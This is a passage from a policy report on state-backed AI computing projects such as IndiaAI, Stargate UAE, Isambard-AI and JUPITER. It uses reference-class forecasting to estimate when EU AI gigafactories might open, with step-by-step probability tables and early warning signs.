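India chose to subsidise the use of private accelerators rather than build a national machine. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a target of at least 10,000 accelerators and a five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees, including about 46 billion for computing. The government invited private data-centre companies to offer their accelerators at agreed prices, and it pays up to 40 per cent of the cost for start-ups, researchers and other approved users. Companies had offered more than 18,000 accelerators by January 2025 and more than 38,000 by the end of that year.

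India reached almost four times its target, years early. But the companies may already have owned many of the accelerators, and the total mixes Nvidia's best chips with others from AMD, Intel and Google. It also counts every accelerator Indian users could rent, whether or not they rented it. One of the largest allocations, 4,096 accelerators for six months, or 11 per cent of the eventual total, went to the start-up Sarvam AI to train an Indian language model.

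Under the Indian arrangement, the government loses little if it overestimates demand. If the subsidy averages 40 rupees an hour, keeping 38,000 accelerators busy all year would cost the government about 13 billion rupees, and the computing budget would last about three and a half years. If users took only a tenth of that time, the government would pay a tenth as much. The companies would bear the cost of the idle chips, though they could rent them to other customers.

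Stargate UAE is closer to a conventional megaproject. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42, OpenAI and their partners announced a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, part of a 5-gigawatt campus. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In October 2025 G42's data-centre company reported that construction was on schedule. The update covered buildings and equipment, so at the end of 2025 the project was funded and under construction, but none of its promised computing was in service.

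At the ratio planned for Loughton, 200 megawatts would power about 92,000 accelerators. G42's American licence covers at most 35,000, so the first phase needs either further licences or imports by the American partners under their own licences. A forecaster should count the 2026 promise as kept only if customers are using 200 megawatts of computing by 31 December. That would be 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity.

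| Project | First promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Full system by the end of 2024, for over £300 million including operation | 5,448 accelerators in July 2025, for £300 million |
| JUPITER | One exaflop in 2023, for at most €500 million | Inaugurated in September 2025 with about 24,000 accelerators, for €500 million |
| IndiaAI Mission | At least 10,000 accelerators within five years | More than 38,000 on offer by the end of 2025 |
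| Stargate UAE | First 200 megawatts in 2026 | Under construction at the end of 2025 |

### How long private builders take

The fastest private builders are far quicker than any of these governments. Elon Musk's company xAI says it installed 100,000 Nvidia accelerators in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024. It started with an empty appliance factory and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. JUPITER's installation took five months, not counting the building work, and averaged about 4,800 accelerators a month, compared with about 25,000 for xAI.

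Memphis is an exceptional case. At Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe began work in June 2024 on a site for Oracle and OpenAI. The first of its eight buildings was running by September 2025, about 15 months later. Isambard-AI took 21 months from its contract and JUPITER took 23, but those times cover whole machines, while Abilene's covers one building in a much larger project. Private projects slip too, and Loughton was one of them. In November 2025 CoreWeave, an American company that rents out accelerators, cut its revenue forecast for the year because a developer was late with a data centre.

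A company can also choose a supplier in days, while JUPITER's tender took nearly nine months. The longer process gives some protection against favouritism and inflated prices, so a government should not simply aim to match xAI's speed. A fair test of a public AI computer is whether it opens within about two years of its contract, as Isambard-AI and JUPITER both did. They missed their dates because the promised schedules were faster than a publicly funded machine was likely to achieve.

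### What the delivered projects had in common

Isambard-AI and JUPITER shared several advantages, and some of the other successes had them too. Most of these advantages were also present in projects that failed or ran late, so they do not guarantee success.

| Advantage | A failed or late project that also had it |
|---|---|
| Power available at the site | Konza, which has a working substation |
| Standard, commercially available chips | Loughton, which planned to use Nvidia's |
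| Money committed by contract | The NHS National Programme for IT |
| A team that had built similar machines | CLAIX-2025 |
| Opening in stages | Konza |
| Users ready to take up the capacity | Loughton, until Microsoft left |

Using standard chips still helps. Special processors left the Fifth Generation project with few users, and JUPITER's only large failure was in its specially designed European chip. But Loughton shows that buying the right chips is not enough to open a site. Experience also helps. Isambard-AI is the fourth machine in its series, and its builders reused a design they had just ordered for Isambard 3. Olympic host cities lack that continuity because each starts with a new team, and Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that every Games with available data had gone over budget, by 159 per cent on average. Aachen's experienced team was still months late, so experience makes long delays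 less likely but does not prevent short ones.

Committed money was essential to both supercomputers, and the EU gigafactories still lack most of the money they need. But firm contracts were not enough to make the NHS programme succeed. Opening in stages worked for Isambard-AI and Aadhaar, but Konza also started with a first phase, and many of its plots are still empty.

Only two advantages, enough power and enough users, separate the delivered computers from the failures. Konza had power but too few users. Loughton lacked power and lost its large customer. Isambard-AI and JUPITER had both advantages, since researchers were waiting for each machine and each site could run it. China's first high-speed lines had the equivalent, because the state controlled the land and passengers already crowded the old trains. The cases are few, and choosing the two advantages after seeing the results has the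 same weakness as Flyvbjerg's choice of the top four project types. The pattern still has to be tested on new projects.

They will also be much larger. An EU gigafactory with 75,000 accelerators would need about 69 megawatts at Isambard-AI's ratio of power to accelerators, nearly 14 times the power available at the Bristol car park where Isambard-AI was built. The builders can order 14 times as many racks from the same factory, but few sites in Europe have that much spare power.

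## Turning the record into a forecast

A government deciding whether to host an AI gigafactory, or a bank deciding whether to lend to one, needs to know how likely the plant is to open by a given date. Reference-class forecasting estimates that probability from the record of past projects. NIC (2020), a presentation to Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, lists three steps: choose a class of similar finished projects, find the spread of their results, and compare the new project with that spread. A forecaster also has to write a precise question beforehand, and to record the forecast and revise it afterwards.

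### From a question to a number

People could disagree about the answer to "Will at least one EU AI gigafactory with 75,000 accelerators be running by 31 December 2028?" even though it gives a quantity and a date. EuroHPC JU counts in H100 units and treats each chip in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks as 7.26 of them, so a site could reach 75,000 with about 10,300 of the newer chips. Someone counting physical chips would require all 75,000. "Running" could mean that the machines are switched on or that customers are using them. A clearer question is whether a single site will have passed EuroHPC JU's technical audit by that date with at least 75,000 H100 units in operation.

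The next task is to choose the class. In 2004 the Department for Transport, Britain's transport ministry, sorted its schemes into groups with statistically similar risks of overrunning. Nobody can do that for gigafactories, because none exists yet. Planners of fusion power stations have the same problem, and according to Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, they combine nuclear plants, large scientific machines, space missions and transport projects into one mixed class, although it is uncertain whether the risks carry over. A gigafactory is easier to split into parts that have precedents. Europe's supercomputers are a good guide to how long the tender will take, commercial data centres to the construction time, and other large grid connections to the wait for power.

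The forecaster then looks at the whole spread of results, not just the average. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy, did this for light-rail lines. A city that accepts a 50 per cent chance of going over budget should add 17 per cent to its planners' estimate, and a city that wants the chance down to 20 per cent should add 57 per cent. On an estimate of £500 million, the budgets would be £585 million and £785 million. The past estimates must also come from the same planning stage as the new one, so the Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* describes comparing final results with estimates from several approval points.

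Evidence about a particular project can justify adjusting the forecast drawn from its class, but only cautiously. A common alternative is to have a panel of experts list the risks and price each one. In the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Public Hearing Transcript for Witness Bent Flyvbjerg* (2018), Flyvbjerg testified that experts are as biased as laypeople, so an optimistic panel produces a budget that is too low. A simple safeguard is to check whether the new project's apparent advantage was more common among projects in the class that finished on time than among those that finished late. If both groups usually had planning permission, for example, having it is no reason to expect the new project to finish on time.

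Finally, the forecaster writes down the probability, the date, the reasons and the events that would change the forecast. People who skip this step can easily misremember a 60 per cent forecast as 30 per cent after the project fails.

### How well it has worked in British transport

The method's largest test has been in Britain. The Treasury required it for its larger projects from 2003, and according to *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, the transport ministry made it the standard way to adjust estimates in 2004. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found an average cost overrun of 5 per cent across 39 large transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. A Treasury review of 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years had found an average of 38 per cent.

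The fall is impressive, but the two samples differ. The Treasury's 50 projects included some outside transport, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which tend to overrun less than buildings or railways. A larger budget also reduces the overrun without reducing the cost. Suppose planners estimate £100 million for a road that will really cost £138 million, an overrun of 38 per cent. If the ministry adds 30 per cent to the estimate, the overrun falls to 6 per cent. The road costs the taxpayer £138 million either way, but with the larger budget the minister who approves it has a much better idea of the price.

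Park's comparison with the United States is stronger evidence. Planners of 68 American transport projects from the same years used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of possible costs from ranges that the planners supply. The American budgets were supposed to be enough for 70 per cent of projects, but were enough for only 53 per cent. The British budgets were supposed to be enough for half of projects, and were enough for 62 per cent. If each British project had an even chance of staying within budget, 62 per cent or more would do so about one time in ten, so the British forecasts were roughly as reliable as promised. If each American project had a 70 per cent chance, a result as poor as 53 per cent would happen less than one time in a hundred.

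Even good forecasts for a group of projects are little help in predicting how one project will turn out. The British results ranged from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over.

Park's study also bears on a disagreement between Flyvbjerg and Kahneman. Flyvbjerg thought the method would achieve little where planners distort their figures for political reasons. Kahneman told Park that it should reduce deliberate distortion too, provided an independent body does the checking, because the forecast starts from past results, not from the planners' figures. Overruns fell in a public system with plenty of political pressure, which favours Kahneman's view. Critics also object that planners who expect the ministry to add 30 per cent may cut their own estimates to compensate, but overruns would not have fallen this far if planners had done so on a large scale.

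The study left out cancelled projects and measured costs only from the point when each project was fully designed. Its most important gap is that, in the period Park studied, the transport ministry applied the method only to costs. There is good evidence that the method predicts road budgets, but no comparable test covers opening dates or the number of users, which matter most for AI plans. American planners have hardly adopted the method, although Flyvbjerg notes that their professional association recommended it in 2005.

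### The cases against their first targets

Ten of the projects described in earlier sections have a measurable target whose date has passed, so they can serve as a rough reference class. Where no count exists for the target date, the table gives a later count as an upper limit.

| Project and first target | Due | Reached by then | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's high-speed rail: 12,000 km | 2020 | Over 100% | Over 100% |
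| Aadhaar: 600 million numbers | March 2014 | About 100%, at the rate of December 2013 | Over 100% |
| Songdo: 250,000 residents | 2020 | 61% (2019) | 80% (2024) |
| Fifth Generation: 1,000 processors | 1992 | At most 51% | 51% |
| Konza: 15,000 jobs | Mid-2019 | At most 23% | 23% (2026) |
| NHS records: 171 acute hospital systems | End of 2007 | At most 11% | 11% (2011) |
| Isambard-AI: 5,448 accelerators | End of 2024 | 3% | 100% |
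| Masdar City: 50,000 residents | 2016 | 1% | 10% (2023) |
| JUPITER: one exaflop | 2023 | 0% | 100% |
| Microsoft and G42 data centre, Kenya: open | May 2026 | 0% | 0% |

On its due date, the median project had reached between 2 and 17 per cent of its target, depending on the true figures for Konza and the NHS. By the latest count, the median is 66 per cent. Two of the ten projects met their targets on time, and four have now met them.

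These figures are too pessimistic for a typical state project, because failures attract more attention than successes. Auditors investigate a runaway health system and journalists visit an empty city, but few people write about a government computing centre that opened on schedule. Suppose that 50 of 100 projects meet their targets, and that writers cover 40 of the 50 failures but only 10 of the 50 successes. Anyone collecting published cases would find a success rate of 20 per cent, the same as in the table, although the true rate is 50 per cent.

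Some of the bias favours success. China's railways, Aadhaar, Isambard-AI and JUPITER are in the table because they are known for having delivered. NEOM, Stargate UAE and the IndiaAI Mission are missing because their deadlines have not passed, although India has already beaten its target. With only ten cases and so much selection, a forecaster should not use either the 20 per cent or the median directly as a base rate.

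In the table, Isambard-AI and JUPITER had almost nothing in service on their due dates but were fully in service within about two years. The two cities with population targets were also late, but they filled slowly and are still short of their targets. The forecast for a public computer therefore depends heavily on the date in the forecast question.

### Will a full-size gigafactory be running by the end of 2028?

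EuroHPC JU's timetable leaves very little time to install 75,000 units by 31 December 2028. The expansion money can't come before 2028 and installation may then take a year, so a consortium could follow every rule and still finish in 2029 or later.

EuroHPC JU sets no upper limit on the number of chips in the first phase, so private investors could speed up the project by paying for all 75,000 units at the start. They have little reason to, because bidders for medium sites earn no extra points for first-phase capacity above 50,000 units, and bidders for large sites earn none above 70,000.

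Four things have to happen. The percentages below are this report's own estimates, and each assumes that the steps above it have already happened.

| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one consortium signs its contract by September 2027 | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| One of those has committed money for all 75,000 units by March 2028 | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| One of those has enough power by autumn 2028 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
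| One of those installs the chips and passes the audit by 31 December 2028 | 20% | 40% | 60% |

JUPITER's tender took nearly nine months. The deadline for large sites was 3 December 2026, so the same pace would lead to a signed contract in early September 2027. Competition between countries helps, and Agence Europe lists five participating countries for the four medium sites, with eight more contributing. But EuroHPC JU can't select a bid until the host country has made a firm financial commitment, and slow national budgets have already delayed the deadline for medium sites to February 2027.

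Funding for the expansion depends on a new seven-year EU budget, and governments adopted the last two only in the December before each began. Even a budget passed on time would leave three months for the financing decision and a second contract. The 25 per cent forecast mostly reflects the chance that private lenders commit early, probably because a large customer has signed.

Winning the EuroHPC JU tender is weak evidence that a site will have power in time. EuroHPC JU suggests 15 to 30 megawatts for the 25,000 units of a medium site's first phase. At that rate, 75,000 units would need 45 to 90 megawatts, and EuroHPC JU asks for 120 unless a bidder can justify less. Bidders have to submit grid agreements with dates, which should remove the worst sites. But the quality of a site's power supply counts for at most 1.6 of the 100 points in the final score. A large bid that barely passes on power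 scores only 0.6 points below one with a perfect power score, while promising 70,000 first-phase units instead of 40,000 adds five points.

**Construction.** Isambard-AI took 21 months from contract to launch, and JUPITER took 23. A consortium that signs in September 2027 would have 15 months. Private builders have been faster, and the first building at Abilene, Texas, took about 15 months, so a 40 per cent chance is plausible for a consortium that already has funding and electricity.

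Multiplying the best guesses, 0.65 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4, gives about 3 per cent. Using the four low figures gives 0.3 per cent, and using the four high ones gives 16 per cent.

### Where the steps depend on each other

The 50 per cent for power already allows for the link between funding and power. Lenders usually want to see a grid connection before they commit billions, so a fully funded consortium is more likely than an ordinary bidder to have power as well. Multiplying the steps as if they were unrelated would make the forecast too low.

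The number of sites matters too, because only one has to succeed. If three consortia had their money and each had a 20 per cent chance of getting power in time, the chance that at least one would get it would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. Extra sites help only with problems that differ from site to site. A late EU budget would hold up the expansion money for all seven sites, so having seven would not protect against that delay.

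Multiplying the steps' probabilities also leaves out routes that nobody listed. A consortium might bid with a data centre it is already building for other customers, which would make the last two steps much shorter. That possibility adds perhaps two percentage points. The final estimate is 5 per cent, and anything from 1 to 15 per cent is defensible.

The 5 per cent forecast mostly reflects a date that the EU's own contracts do not require anyone to meet, and is not a prediction that the gigafactories will fail.

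### An easier question and a harder one

If the target is instead for at least one gigafactory to open its first phase, with 25,000 or 40,000 units, by the end of 2030, the expansion money no longer matters and builders have three years. The chance that a consortium signs by the end of 2027 is about 85 per cent. It is not higher because the firm €1 billion belongs to an EU budget that ends that December, though EuroHPC JU can turn to a reserve list, which lasts for at least a year, if a winner withdraws. Given a signature, the chances are about 90 per cent that the private money arrives, 95 per cent that the power does and 95 per cent that construction finishes in time. Multiplying the four gives an overall chance of 69 per cent, with a reasonable range of 50 to 85.

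| Question | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of one site open by the end of 2030 | 70% | 50–85% |
| 75,000 units running at one site by the end of 2028 | 5% | 1–15% |
| The same, with European firms using most of its hours in 2029 | 1% | Under 5% |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from the funding step. Raising it from 25 to 90 per cent multiplies the result by 3.6, more than any other change.

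If a site does reach 75,000 units by the end of 2028, there is perhaps a 20 per cent chance that European firms will use more than half of its computing hours in 2029. Open Future cites the European Commission's assessment that operators often lease new data-centre space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment sooner. The site that opens first will probably be the one with the largest early customer, which will probably be American, so opening quickly makes majority European use less likely.

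The result might also be impossible to judge. A public board will monitor the types of users at each site, but the call does not clearly require it to publish each type's share of the hours.

### Comparing official and private forecasts

The main public forecast for the gigafactories is EuroHPC JU's timetable, which puts contracts in 2027 and the first opening no more than 18 months later. It gives no probability for either date. The earlier plan, from 2025, allowed for construction to begin in 2026 and has already proved wrong.

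Sightline Climate's estimate is more useful because it gives a range. It estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected worldwide in 2026 could be delayed, which implies that 50 to 70 per cent would arrive on time. The 40 per cent for construction above is rightly lower, because Sightline counted capacity that developers expected within the year, while no gigafactory consortium has a contract.

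The two forecasts will be easy to score. If the answer to the question about 2028 is no, a forecaster who gave it 5 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.0025, and one who took the official ambition at face value and gave it 80 per cent gets 0.64. One result can't prove that either forecaster is good. A fair test would need dozens of questions about different projects, all written down in advance.

### Which early signs should change a forecast most?

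How much a piece of news about a project should change the forecast depends on how much more common that news is among on-time projects than late ones. Suppose 80 of 100 on-time computing centres had a firm date for their grid connection two years before opening, but only 20 of 100 late ones did. A firm date is then four times as common among on-time centres, so a forecaster who learns that a centre has one multiplies its odds of opening on time by four. A 30 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, becomes odds of 12 to 7, or about 63 per cent.

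The multipliers in the table are estimates based on the cases in earlier sections, because nobody has counted these signs across enough projects to measure the multipliers. They apply to a state-backed computing centre that starts with a 30 per cent chance of opening on time.

| Early sign | Multiply the odds by | New chance | A case that limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed grid connection with a firm date | 4 | 63% | Loughton had an agreement, but its power was late |
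| Budget law that commits the money | 2.5 | 52% | The NHS programme had firm contracts and still failed |
| Anchor customer with a binding contract | 2 | 46% | Microsoft left Loughton |
| Plan to open in stages | 1.5 | 39% | Konza opened in stages and is still mostly empty |
| Chip order | 1.2 | 34% | Loughton had chosen its chips |

The grid connection comes first because it is usually the slowest input, and a government can't easily shorten the wait by spending more. The connection date matters more than whether the agreement is signed. If the agreement depends on unfinished work elsewhere on the network, the forecast should apply a multiplier of perhaps 1.3, because Loughton had an agreement of that kind.

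A budget law is weaker evidence that a project will finish on time, because money is necessary but rarely sufficient. It is still much stronger evidence than a minister's announcement, which should not change the forecast because late and punctual projects both have one.

EuroHPC JU accepts letters of intent and memoranda of understanding, as well as signed contracts, as evidence of customer demand. A company gives up almost nothing by signing a letter of intent, so the letter should barely change the forecast. If the forecast is about whether the centre will be used, rather than whether it will open, a binding contract from the promised users moves to the top of the table, because an empty centre can still open on time.

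A plan to open in stages makes it much more likely that part of a project will open, but only slightly more likely that all of it will. At Isambard-AI, the first accelerators came quickly and the rest were late. Chip orders deserve the least weight because a buyer with money can usually place one quickly, and a government can order chips even for a building that has no electricity. If a country needs an American export licence, its order deserves more weight once Washington has granted the licence.

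Forecasters should not apply all five multipliers in full to the same project, because the signs overlap. A customer often signs because the grid connection is firm, and a bank often lends because the customer has signed. Multiplying the odds by all five would raise the forecast from 30 per cent to 94 per cent, which is far too confident. A crude but sensible correction is to count the strongest sign in full and the others at about half their effect.

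A missing sign also matters, especially once it is overdue. The lack of a grid connection means little three years before the opening date, but one year before, it is usually decisive evidence that the project will open late.

The order changes when one step is much more doubtful than the others. For 75,000 units by the end of 2028, that step is funding, so an EU budget that includes the expansion funds would matter more than any single grid agreement. The other useful dates are 4 February 2027, when bids for medium sites close, and September 2027, by which time a contract needs to be in place. The delivery of Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale supercomputer, will also add evidence about the reference class. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected date. If the machine arrives on time, forecasters should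 raise their estimates for the construction step a little, and if it slips by a year they should lower them.

The forecast is the product of the probabilities of each step, so it is simple to revise. If a consortium has signed its contract and secured money for all 75,000 units by March 2028, only power and construction remain, and the estimate rises from 5 per cent to at least 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. If the EU still has no new budget by then and no private lender has stepped in, the estimate should fall to about 1 per cent.
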